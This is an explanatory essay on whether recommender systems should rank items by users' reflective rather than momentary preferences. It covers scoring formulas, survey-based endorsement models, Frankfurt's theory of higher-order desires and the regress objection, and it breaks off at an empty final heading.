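# Objections to favouring reflective over momentary preferences in recommender systems

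## What it means to rank on reflective rather than momentary preferences

A recommender system selects a few items from a very large stock to show a particular person, and ranks them. Recommender systems fill the home page of YouTube, the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X, and the suggestions on Netflix and Spotify. On social media, most of them rank items mainly by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the person is to click, watch, like, comment or share. Engagement is evidence of a momentary preference, which is what someone is inclined to choose at the time. Critics want these systems to give more weight to reflective preferences, meaning what a person endorses wanting when they step back and consider it. In practice, this means changing the ranking formula. In an early statement of this view, *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) urged designers to listen to what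 users say as well as observe what they do, and imagined recommenders that would support people's "better selves".

### From millions of items to one ordered feed

Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the usual recommender design from company blog posts, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents. A platform first removes items that break its rules. A fast, rough method then cuts the remaining pool, which may hold millions of items, to about 500 candidates that might interest the user. A slower, more accurate model scores each candidate, and a last pass adjusts the order so that, for instance, one author does not fill five places in a row. The numbers vary by platform. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put the pool for X's main timeline at about 1,700 posts, drawn partly from accounts the user follows and partly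 from accounts they don't.

The score is supposed to capture the value of showing this item to this user in this context, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) puts it. Nobody can observe that value directly, so platforms build it out of things they can predict. Models trained on past behaviour estimate the probability that the user will take each of several actions. X (2026) lists fifteen for its current system, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on a post and following its author, but also blocking, muting and reporting. The score is a weighted sum:

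score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post likely to provoke them ranks lower.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that in the algorithm X made public in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. A one-in-ten chance of a reply therefore counted for more than a certain retweet. In August 2026 X published new weights, which cut the reply to 5.0. Li and Gao distinguish estimating how users will react, which is a forecasting task, from deciding how much each reaction counts, which is "a judgment made by the platform". More data will improve the forecast, but data can determine the weights only after the platform has chosen some further goal for them to serve.

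Often that goal is retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with practitioners from seven large platforms. It reports no consensus on how to estimate the weights that would maximise retention. Some weights also change in meaning. Thorburn and colleagues point out that if a designer enlarges the "like" button, people press it more readily and a like becomes weaker evidence of anything.

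No real platform ranks on engagement alone. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) gives an illustrative formula, taken from Thorburn and colleagues, that weights the probability of a like by 1, a comment by 3 and a share by 10, then subtracts 10 times the probability that the item is clickbait. A term for reflective endorsement would therefore be added to a sum that already includes more than engagement.

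### Adding survey answers to the sum

Because a platform cannot ask every user about every item, it can ask a few users about a few items and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes this procedure for Facebook's short-video feed. Each day Meta picks a random share of viewing sessions and shows a single question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with a scale from 1 to 5. It reduces the answers to roughly yes or no and trains a small model to predict the probability of "yes" for any user and video. That probability enters the final ranking formula, which gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match and lowers those with a low one.

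The small model's main inputs are the large ranking model's existing predictions about likes, watching and so on. It is tuned to match what people say, but it has no separate source of information about what they think. Meta reports an accuracy of 71.5%, up from 59.5% for the rule of thumb it used before. About 37% of the videos the model identifies as a match are not a match according to the viewer. At the 2024 workshop, where five of the seven platforms said they used such surveys, one reported a typical correlation of around 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in what people say.

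Another group of Meta researchers, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, published the rule by which a prediction p changes the score:

- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus;
- if p is below 0.38, subtract a penalty that grows as p falls;
- in between, change nothing.

The caution is deliberate: the model affects the feed only where it is fairly confident.

They instead asked how likely the viewer was to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", and compared the answers with those to Meta's interest question and to a third question, "Was this video worth your time?" Each question drew roughly 60,000 to 75,000 responses across 18 countries. Answers to the return question overlapped only partly with the others, correlating at 0.63 with "worth your time" and at 0.58 with interest. These correlations are best taken as rough, because the confidence intervals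 printed beside them do not contain them. Adding the return answer to a model predicting who would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%, while adding either of the other answers made no significant difference.

A platform that decides to "use surveys" must still decide which attitude to ask about. Cunningham and colleagues heard from several participants that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" get significantly different answers, and that on five-point scales it is hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5. They add that a platform can experiment with wording until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention.

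### Different things called a preference

Arguments about what users "really want" often conflate several ideas. The table separates them, using the example of an invented viewer who watches a lot of celebrity gossip.

| Term | Meaning | The viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary preference | What she is inclined to choose at the time | She taps the gossip clip and watches it to the end |
| Stated preference | What she says she wants when asked | She gives the clip two stars out of five |
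| Reflective preference | What she endorses wanting when she steps back and considers it | Having thought about it, she wants some gossip in her feed, but less |
| Ideal preference | What she says she would ideally want, as opposed to what she actually wants | Ideally, she says, she would watch only lectures |
| Second-order desire | A desire about her own desires | She wishes that gossip did not appeal to her |

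Economists also use the term revealed preference, for a preference inferred from what a person chooses. It has high standing because saying you want something commits you to nothing. In an example from Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, people say they want a town centre with independent bookshops, then order online until the bookshops close. Stafford thinks it is only partly right to trust behaviour over words.

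A stated preference is evidence of a reflective one, but sometimes poor evidence. The viewer could truthfully tell Meta that a gossip clip matches her interests "a great deal" and still want less gossip. She could also expect to come back for more tomorrow and be dismayed by that. Of the three questions that Bakhshi and colleagues compared, only "worth your time" comes close to measuring her endorsement.

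Second-order desires are even easier to confuse with reflective preferences. Brown, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, describes second-order desires as the ones "we reflectively endorse", but the two can differ. Someone can wish she loved opera and still decide, after thinking about it, that she does not want it in her feed tonight because it would bore her. Ashton and Franklin (2022) call a preference about a preference a meta-preference. In their terms, liking something and being glad of it is a "righteous pleasure", while liking it and wishing one did not is a "guilty pleasure". They divide dislikes in the same way. A contented gossip fan and a guilty one may leave identical records, so a system that learns only from behaviour may be unable to tell them apart.

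Ideals can leave out practical limits that reflective preferences take into account. A viewer describing her ideal feed may ignore her job, her tiredness and her limited patience. When she considers everything, she may instead endorse two lectures a week and some comedy. A feed built on her ideal would demand far more of her, so an objection that succeeds against ideals may not apply to reflective preferences.

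Another confusion is between what a person endorses and what is good for her. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) ask whether a platform that can infer that a user has an eating disorder may, or even must, withhold dieting videos she has said she wants to see. Withholding them for her own good would be paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choices for that person's benefit. Ranking on reflective preferences is at least supposed to be justified by what she herself endorses.

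Some writers also use "reflective" to mean mentally effortful. Li and Gao class replies and quotations as slow, reflective responses because they require reading and writing, and likes and retweets as fast ones. But a person can put effort into a response without endorsing what prompted it, as when she writes a careful reply to a post she would rather never have seen.

### Before, during and after

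People also judge the same item differently at different times. YouTube says it first relied heavily on clicks, which record a judgment people make from the title and thumbnail before they watch. In 2011 it noticed that a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on one video after another and find only people in their bedrooms talking about the match, so in 2012 it added watch time, which records what people do while viewing. Views immediately fell by 20%. But people sometimes stay up late watching random videos and regret it, so YouTube now also asks some viewers afterwards to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts only videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict the ratings for everyone else.

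No moment is obviously the right one to ask people for their reflective preferences. Before viewing, a person has the least information but is not yet absorbed. Afterwards she knows what the video was like, but the mood it put her in may affect her answer. Bakhshi and colleagues asked immediately after the video, while the experience was fresh, which reduces memory errors but leaves little time to step back. Their "worth your time" question is about the video just watched and their return question is about the future, but people answer both in the middle of a session. Some platforms create more distance by asking about the last session at the start of the next one. Users can also decide in advance by muting a word or choosing topics, though on most platforms only a few percent use these controls. A judgment made the next morning is more reflective in the ordinary sense, but it is harder to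 connect to any single video.

### A worked example

Suppose two items compete for the top place in the viewer's feed: a gossip clip, and an explainer about how interest rates work. All the numbers here are invented. For each item the platform has an engagement score between 0 and 1, which sums up the predicted clicks, watching and sharing, and an endorsement score between 0 and 1, which is the predicted probability that she would, on reflection, want the item in her feed. The clip has 0.52 for engagement and 0.30 for endorsement. The explainer has 0.40 and 0.60. The platform combines them with a single weight w:

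score = (1 − w) × engagement + w × endorsement

For the clip, this works out as 0.52 − 0.22w, and for the explainer, as 0.40 + 0.20w. The two are equal when 0.42w = 0.12, so w is about 0.29.

| w | Gossip clip | Explainer | First in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.520 | 0.400 | Clip |
| 0.20 | 0.476 | 0.440 | Clip |
| 0.29 | 0.456 | 0.458 | Explainer |
| 0.50 | 0.410 | 0.500 | Explainer |

The value of w at which the explainer overtakes the clip depends on how far apart the survey model's predictions for them are. A model with weak evidence tends to make predictions close to the average. If it predicted 0.42 for the clip and 0.48 for the explainer, the explainer would not overtake the clip until w reached about 0.67, even though the viewer's opinion of the two had not changed.

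The arithmetic does not determine w. A company may raise it for commercial reasons. Meta reports that its survey model increased both engagement and retention, and as long as that holds, the company gives nothing up. Critics of engagement ranking want platforms to keep raising w even after doing so reduces clicks and viewing time, because they think reflective preferences have the better claim to be followed. The dispute is over what could justify that step. Retention figures cannot, and neither can the usual defence that recommenders satisfy people's preferences, because the question is which preferences should count. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, go further and deny that recommenders have a coherent normative foundation.

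Some opponents of raising w argue that desires about desires have no clear stopping point, since one can always ask whether a person endorses her endorsement. Others doubt that the self who reflects is the true one, or suspect that designers who speak of better selves are promoting the tastes of an educated elite. Still others hold that neither the momentary nor the reflective preference should be treated as final. Opponents also object to how reflective preferences are measured, arguing that survey answers describe the person someone would like to be, and that people who are calm misjudge what they will want when they are tired or tempted.

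## The case for giving reflective preferences priority

A viewer may keep tapping gossip clips while wishing that she didn't. A platform that ranks by engagement uses her taps to choose what to show her. Critics want it to follow her wish instead, and several of them justify this with an account of free will that is decades older than social media.

### Making a desire one's own

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other animals in the structure of their wills. Many animals have first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something. He thinks only humans have second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have certain desires. Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act, and "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be one's will.

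Not every second-order desire is a second-order volition, which is a desire that a particular desire move one to act. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving, so as to understand them better, but does not want it to move him to take the drug. Someone who wishes she loved opera also lacks a volition, because she has no desire for opera yet and so cannot want that desire to be what moves her tonight. What critics of engagement ranking mean by reflective preferences is therefore closer to second-order volitions than to second-order desires in general.

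Frankfurt's main example compares addicts who have the same physical craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win, but it always loses. Because he sides with that desire, Frankfurt thinks the addict can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own, even though the craving is literally his. A "wanton" addict may have the same conflict but doesn't care which desire wins. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. His will is not free, because the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. But Frankfurt holds that he still takes the drug freely, since he takes it because he wants to and wants that desire to move him.

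Three viewers with identical histories of watching gossip could differ in the same way. One is content with the habit, so a platform that shows her more gossip helps her act on a desire she endorses. Another is fighting the habit, and showing her more serves a desire she rejects. The third has never thought about it, so she has no reflective preference to follow and the platform has only her behaviour to go on.

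Frankfurt's account of second-order volitions suits critics of engagement ranking because a platform could follow these volitions without holding any view about which desires are good or how people should live. Frankfurt notes that they need not be moral, and that a person may form them capriciously and without serious thought. But a whim about one's own desires is hardly what a person endorses on reflection, so ranking by considered endorsement requires a standard of consideration that Frankfurt leaves out. He was also writing about freedom and responsibility, not what a company owes its customers, so applying his account to recommender systems takes a further argument.

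### Twelve seconds on one video

Brown uses the term volitional alignment for acting on desires one endorses, and he treats it as part of being one's authentic self. His example is a lawyer who took up the profession to please her parents and wishes she were a painter. Anyone inferring her preferences from her daily work would conclude that she wants to practise law. In Brown's view, her second-order desires make her who she really is, even though they don't direct what she does.

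Brown then considers what a recommender could learn from a small piece of behaviour. He scrolls past one video, x, and stops at another, y, for twelve seconds. He offers six explanations:

- he enjoys videos like y and would like more of them;
- y caught his eye, and he has no second-order preference between videos like x and videos like y;
- y caught his eye, but he thinks such videos are a waste of time and would rather have ones like x;
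- y caught his eye, but he thinks both are a waste of time and would rather have some third kind;
- he wasn't watching at all, because his spouse was talking to him;
- he hate-watched it and wants no more.

The platform records twelve seconds in every case and will probably recommend more videos like y, but he wants them only in the first case. The point comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that nobody can infer people's preferences from their choices alone. Brown illustrates it with a smoker lighting up, who may be enjoying a well-deserved reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. He concludes that recommenders frustrate second-order desires "by design", which doesn't require anyone at the company to intend it.

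The six explanations are not equally damaging. Interruptions by a talkative spouse fall on every kind of content, so they largely cancel out over thousands of videos. Hate-watching may show up in other signals, such as blocking and muting. Attention that the viewer disowns is a harder problem, because it recurs whenever the same sort of video appears, and more data only strengthens the pattern. Brown's claim that behaviour cannot reveal second-order desires is therefore too strong for some of his own cases. It holds up best for the distinction that matters most to his argument, between the ashamed viewer and the contented one.

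There is also reason to expect the errors to favour momentary reactions. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments because they are more frequent and more alike from person to person. A system trained to predict behaviour therefore learns them best, shows people more of what provokes them, and then trains on the resulting reactions. Lerman presents this as a framework and a research agenda, so the size of the effect has yet to be measured. She wants platforms to ask for reflective preferences directly, through surveys and exercises that prompt people to deliberate.

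Brown agrees that a better recommender would almost have to ask users what they want. He still sees some good in behavioural ranking, and credits it with helping the journalist Ellie House realise that she was bisexual.

### Clickbait, and goals that nobody has

Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, describe a more familiar conflict. A person may find it hard to resist headlines about what a 1990s star looks like now. She may also care about getting things done, knowing what is true and spending less time on screens, and so have a higher-order preference not to be tempted by such headlines. A platform that bases its recommendations on her clicks will show her more of these headlines.

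Another of Schuster and Lazar's cases is harder to fix. Someone reads every post by a depressed friend because she is hooked on the drama, and she dislikes this about herself. She does care about the friend and wishes that concern were what drew her in. Changing the ranking would achieve little, since on reflection she would still want the posts in her feed. She rejects her reason for reading them, which an endorsement score attached to each item cannot capture. Schuster and Lazar also support the proposal only in part. Their main standard is what people have a duty to attend to, which may differ from what those people endorse, and they think it morally better to notice a friend's trouble for one's own reasons than because a feed brought it up.

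James Williams, who worked at Google before turning to philosophy, makes the broadest complaint. In *Stand Out of Our Light*, Williams (2018) asks readers to compare their own goals, such as learning the piano or spending more time with family, with the metrics on a product team's dashboard, such as views, clicks and time on site. He likens technology designed around those metrics to a GPS that keeps taking its owner to the wrong address. Nobody, he says, wakes up wondering how much time they could spend on social media that day.

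Borrowing from Frankfurt, Williams distinguishes three things that distraction can damage. The "spotlight" of attention lets us do what we want to do, and the "starlight" lets us be who we want to be. The "daylight" consists of capacities such as reflection and reasoning, which let us "want what we want to want". He offers this as a way of thinking about the problem, not as a scientific claim. If he is right about the daylight, engagement ranking not only ignores reflective preferences but also makes people worse at forming them. That would also make it harder to trust what heavy users say they want on reflection.

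His reason for favouring reflective preferences differs from Frankfurt's. Whatever people want, nobody wants to regret it later, so he thinks technology should keep bringing us back to the perspective from which we can foresee our regrets.

The complaint that users don't aim to raise the figures on a company's dashboard is weaker than it seems. Diners don't aim to maximise a restaurant's takings either, but the restaurant may still feed them well. The important question is whether customers get more of what they want when the company's figures rise.

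### How a well-meaning platform can go wrong

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) open *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host, meaning well, takes this as a sign that the guest wants more and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. Kleinberg and colleagues ask what would happen to a platform that cared only about its users' welfare but, like the host, could see only what they consumed.

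They divide the user into two decision-makers. System 2 looks ahead, and system 1 reacts to whatever is on the screen. A visit works like this:

1. System 2 estimates whether a visit will be worthwhile, allowing for what system 1 will do, and opens the platform only if it will.
2. While system 2 is interested, each item has an average value to it of v̄. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
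3. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Otherwise it is done, and further items are worth nothing to it.
4. With probability p, the item also appeals to system 1, and the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't appeal, system 2 decides, and leaves if it is done.

They call p the "moreishness" of the content, after food that makes people want one more bite. On average, system 2 is interested for 1/(1 − q) items and gains v̄ − W from each. After that, system 1 keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, and each of those costs W. The expected totals for a visit are:

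utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Moreishness increases the number of items a user views but lowers the user's utility. If that utility would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero.

For a numerical case, let v̄ be 2, W be 1 and q be 0.8, so that system 2 wants five items on average.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Utility to system 2 |
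|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

As the platform makes its content more moreish, it sees viewing double from five items to ten, while the user's utility falls from 5 to zero. If the platform goes slightly further, the user quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform changes only moreishness (p), engagement peaks exactly where the user gets no benefit from visiting.

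But a rise from five items to nine could also mean that the user is better off. Suppose that p stays at 0 and the platform raises q to about 0.89 by finding content that holds system 2's interest for longer. The user again views nine items, but utility is now 9 instead of 1. The platform cannot distinguish these two cases from session length alone.

Moreishness is not always bad. If more moreish items were also better, with v̄ equal to 2 + p, utility would rise from 5 to about 6.5 as p went from 0 to 0.55, then start to fall. Nor does the model imply that maximising engagement is always bad, since this comes close to maximising utility when nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

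Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a platform to find out whether people value its content on reflection or just find it hard to stop consuming. It can check whether people report being happier after longer sessions. It can count visitors as well as minutes, because longer sessions among fewer people suggest that some are deciding on reflection to stay away. It can insert a reminder to take a break and see how many people leave immediately. If autoplay increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than the viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. Several of these tests use behaviour, which further qualifies Brown's argument, because a decision to open an app may be good evidence of what someone endorses even when the scrolling that follows is not.

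That depends on system 2 deciding whether to open the app, and often it may not. As a schoolboy, Williams put the game *Tetris* on his calculator and soon found himself starting it without having decided to.

The model also cannot show that system 2 should be in charge. Kleinberg and colleagues say that they treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, and "utility" in their formulas means utility to system 2. Their result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose that system 1 enjoys each extra item by some amount b, and that this enjoyment counts too. The extra items then contribute (b − W) × p/(1 − p) instead of a pure loss, and whenever b is greater than W, more scrolling makes the person better off. In the table, the four extra items at p = 0.80 would benefit anyone who valued the fun more than the time. The model shows only that, if the reflective side is the one that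 counts, a platform can harm its users while sincerely trying to please them.

### Paying for a limit

People sometimes accept limits on themselves, and even give up money, to act on their reflective preferences. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app, which users usually could not override on the spot. Although nobody paid them to use the limits, 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them to the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

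In a separate treatment, participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, and were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less several weeks after the payments stopped. The economists took this as a sign of habit, in which using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. They combined both results in a model and estimated that self-control problems, meaning that people use the apps more than they would have chosen in advance, account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. Unlike the 22 minutes, which is a measured effect, this estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how habits build up.

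This is better evidence than a complaint in a survey, because setting a limit and giving up money for it are choices, which even an economist who trusts only revealed preferences has to count. Unlike Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who loses every time, many participants cut back noticeably once they had a simple tool. However, the survey led them through setting limits that matched their self-reported ideal use, so some limits may at first have expressed an ideal preference more than a reflective one. Most people kept their limits for twelve weeks, which suggests that they meant them. Still, Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the feature would have had a smaller effect.

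In their policy brief *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song show how much self-control problems vary between people. These problems added less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% had no wish to change how much they used their phones. The estimated loss is modest, at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for the whole United States. By comparison, estimates of the value that a single platform gives American users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion. Allcott and colleagues stress that people can use something more than they would like and still gain a lot from it. They add that short-form video has grown dramatically since 2020, so the results may be different now.

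Other experiments, in which people gave up a platform altogether, support the same conclusion. Four weeks without Facebook raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and another study found a gain of about 0.05 from five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram.

This evidence concerns how long people spend on their phones, whereas ranking determines what they see there. Someone could want to spend twenty minutes less on her feed without wanting to change what it shows. The experiment shows that many people have reflective preferences that conflict with their behaviour and will act on them when they can, but it doesn't show that they want their feeds ranked differently.

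### What the case depends on

Three premises carry the argument from these observations to a different ranking formula, and opponents dispute all of them.

The case for giving reflective preferences priority requires that a person's endorsement count for more than her behaviour when the two conflict. Frankfurt argues for something close to this, Williams appeals to regret, and Kleinberg and colleagues assume it. Evidence about time limits cannot settle the matter, because people's willingness to pay to restrain themselves does not establish that their preference for restraint should take priority.

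Platforms also have to be able to measure what people endorse. Brown's argument depends on this more than engagement ranking did, because the less reliable behaviour is as evidence, the more a platform must rely on people knowing what they endorse and reporting it accurately.

Finally, designers have to be able to act on the measurements without substituting their own ideals for the user's. The critics' examples give some reason to doubt that they can. Brown's lawyer longs to paint, Schuster and Lazar's reader would rather have accurate information than clickbait, and Williams's readers hope to learn the piano. None of these people wishes, on reflection, that she watched more gossip and fewer lectures, although on Frankfurt's account that wish would have the same standing.

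## The objection that higher-order desires have no stopping point

If a person's endorsement is to count for more than her behaviour, there must be a reason why. On a simple reading of Frankfurt's theory, a desire is truly a person's own when she has a higher-order desire in its favour. But the higher-order desire is also a desire, so one can ask what makes it her own. If the answer is a still higher desire, the same question arises again, and philosophers call this kind of argument a regress.

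### The regress, premise by premise

1. A desire has authority, meaning that satisfying it counts as giving the person what she really wants, only if she has a desire one level up that endorses it.
2. A desire that lacks authority cannot give authority to another.
3. Premise 1 holds at every level, for desires about desires as much as for a desire to watch gossip.
4. Nobody has an endless series of desires, so every series has a topmost desire that no other desire endorses.
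5. Therefore the topmost desire lacks authority, so does the one below it, and so on down to the bottom.

Taken at face value, the conclusion implies that nobody really wants anything, which is as bad for engagement ranking as for its critics. Opponents of reflective ranking use the conclusion as a reason to reject premise 1. If desires don't need endorsement, a platform may go back to ranking by what people do. Defenders of reflective ranking have to find something that has authority without being endorsed by a higher-order desire.

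Suppose that the gossip viewer, who disapproves of her craving, also resents that disapproval. After a day's work, she wants to relax without judging herself. On Sunday evening, she may suspect that her resentment is only an excuse.

| Level | She wants | A platform that stops here |
|---|---|---|
| First | to watch the gossip clip | shows the clip |
| Second | her craving for gossip not to decide what she watches | holds it back |
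| Third | her disapproval of gossip not to decide it | shows the clip |
| Fourth | her resentment of that disapproval not to decide it either | holds it back |

The choice of level can change which item ranks first. In the earlier example, the gossip clip had an endorsement score of 0.30 and the explainer about interest rates had 0.60. Suppose that 0.30 reflects the viewer's disapproval, and that a question that reminded her of her resentment would raise it to 0.60. The clip would then come first at every value of w below 1, because it has the higher engagement score.

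Critics of engagement ranking usually stop at second-order desires, which are desires about what to want, but nothing in Frankfurt's hierarchy justifies stopping there. If a platform followed the highest-order desire a user had reached, her feed would depend on how long she happened to think or how many questions the survey asked. A faint, passing doubt about a disapproval she had held for years could also override it. The platform could instead follow her strongest desire, but then it would no longer matter whether that desire was about another desire.

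The table may also make her desires look more orderly than they are. She can resent her own disapproval without endorsing gossip, since losing the disapproval would only leave her craving unopposed. Or the resentment may be a second-order desire, a wish to be someone who enjoys gossip without fuss, which conflicts with her wish to be someone who doesn't care for it. Frankfurt allows for such conflicts and thinks that a severe one can leave a person with no second-order volition. Her problem would then be a conflict between second-order desires, which adding higher-order desires might not resolve.

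### Why a higher desire should win at all

Writers often conflate the regress with Gary Watson's objection to Frankfurt. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires, having them but not caring which wins. Since these are "simply desires", he argued, bringing them into a conflict only adds more competing desires.

We can see how the regress objection differs from Watson's by imagining someone with an infinite mind, who has an endless series of desires, each endorsing the one below. Premise 4 is false of her, so the regress argument fails in her case. Watson's objection still applies, because she might not care about any of the higher desires, even though she has infinitely many. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) also treats the authority of higher-order desires and the regress as separate problems.

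Watson's point is harder for a platform to answer. In the ranking formula, the endorsement score is just one more term in a sum. Calling it "reflective" does not explain why it should have a large weight, nor would stopping the regress with an arbitrary rule.

### Desires that someone else put there

The philosopher Marilyn Friedman and others have worried that upbringing or pressure can instil second-order desires as well as first-order ones. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II*, a set of lecture notes, uses hypnosis as an example. If a hypnotist implants a second-order desire in you and you bring your other desires into line with it, Frankfurt's account seems to imply that your will is free. Requiring a third-order desire as well doesn't help, because the hypnotist can implant that too.

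Other cases are more ordinary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses Thomas Hill's "Deferential Wife", who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and treats her own interests as less important than his. She seems to identify wholeheartedly with her deference. Another example is a successful college student who feels bad about not having "the right look" and spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. On one analysis, she has absorbed the fashion industry's norms. If she also endorses those norms, a feed that followed her reflective preferences might show her more beauty tutorials.

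Similarly, the gossip viewer may disapprove of gossip because her parents told her that only stupid people liked it. Her resentment, or even her craving, could then be more her own than the disapproval is.

But the craving also has a history, and a recommender may be part of it. A desire also isn't suspect merely because other people shaped it. Copp, in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, argues that we might have no values at all without the influence of family and culture, and that children become capable of autonomy by being socialised. Anyone who raises the worry therefore needs a way to tell upbringing from indoctrination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes one suggestion, that indoctrination takes away a person's ability to question her own attitudes. Theories like Frankfurt's cannot use this test as they stand, because in them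 the origin of higher-order attitudes is irrelevant.

According to *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Friedman later took the permissive view that even a woman who stays in an abusive relationship can be autonomous, if she has reflected critically and rejected the alternatives. *Life as an Adjunct* draws on Friedman and Diana Meyers for the related idea that people can use self-reflection to review the conventional norms that shaped them.

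*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes replies to the regress that appeal to the structure of a person's will, as Frankfurt's does, from those that appeal to the procedure by which she arrived at it. On the procedural view, a platform could ask her whether she has ever seriously reconsidered her view of gossip, which "Was this video worth your time?" does not cover. But the regress can start again, because someone could then ask where she learned her standards for reconsidering things.

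### Frankfurt's three attempts to end the series

Frankfurt recognised this difficulty in 1971, writing that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep a person from refusing to identify with any desire until she has formed one at the next level up. He thought that giving in to this tendency would destroy her as a person, but he believed that the series could end without being cut off arbitrarily. For example, a man might want, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If someone asks whether he wants to want to be moved by it, he can properly reply that the question does not arise, because he has identified himself decisively with the desire.

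Frankfurt offered two ways to understand this and thought the choice between them fairly unimportant. The man's commitment may implicitly generate an endless series of confirming desires, in which case premise 4 is false. Or it may make questions about higher levels pointless, so that a second-order desire can have authority without further endorsement and premise 3 is false.

Watson found both versions arbitrary. He objected that calling a commitment decisive only asserts that the regress of desires has ended. If decisive commitment is what matters, higher-order desires seem unnecessary, since a person can commit to working without forming any desire about their desire to work.

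In his 1980s essay "Identification and Wholeheartedness", Frankfurt conceded that he had been obscure and tried again to answer the objection. Rostbøll (2004) reconstructs the argument in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*. Someone who has solved an arithmetic problem could keep checking the answer forever. At some point she accepts it without reservation, believing that further accurate checks would only confirm it. Stopping there is not arbitrary, because she has no conflict or doubt left to resolve. Frankfurt thought that a person could stop reviewing her desires in the same way, through a decision that makes one of them fully her own.

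The comparison with arithmetic is weaker than it looks. A sum has a right answer whether or not anyone calculates it, so agreement between several calculations is a good reason to stop checking. But if a person's decision determines what she really wants, there was no earlier answer for her to check, and her lack of doubt isn't evidence that she got it right. Rostbøll adds, following Michael Bratman, that people can make decisions they don't identify with.

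Frankfurt's third attempt, in "The Faintest Passion" (1992), replaced decision with satisfaction. A person is satisfied with a desire when she has no interest in changing how things stand. She need not judge that things are good or choose to leave them alone. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) states the condition negatively, requiring that she have no still higher-order aversion, at any level, to the endorsing desire.

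The appeal to satisfaction does stop the regress. Earlier versions seemed to need another endorsement at each level, whereas satisfaction requires only the absence of any objection, and an absence doesn't need endorsing. But satisfaction may be too easy to achieve. Rostbøll argues that the satisfied person comes very close to Frankfurt's own description of the wanton, who has no interest in which desires move him. He thinks we also have to know how the person came to be satisfied. This brings back the worry about upbringing, since the Deferential Wife appears to be perfectly satisfied.

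The gossip viewer has the opposite problem. She resents her disapproval of her habit, so she is not satisfied with that disapproval, and on Frankfurt's view an ambivalent person has no position with which she identifies. A platform therefore could not use his theory to determine what she really wants. The theory works best for people who disapprove of their habits and are satisfied with their disapproval, and it provides no guidance for the people who are most conflicted.

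Satisfaction would be hard to detect even in the easier cases. Someone who never changes her feed settings may be satisfied, or may not know they exist. A survey could ask whether she wants less gossip and then whether anything about that wish bothers her. A "yes" to the second question would be good evidence of conflict, but a "no" could come from either a wholehearted person or one who had never thought about it. That distinction is the one that matters most for Frankfurt's account.

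### Asking what is worth watching

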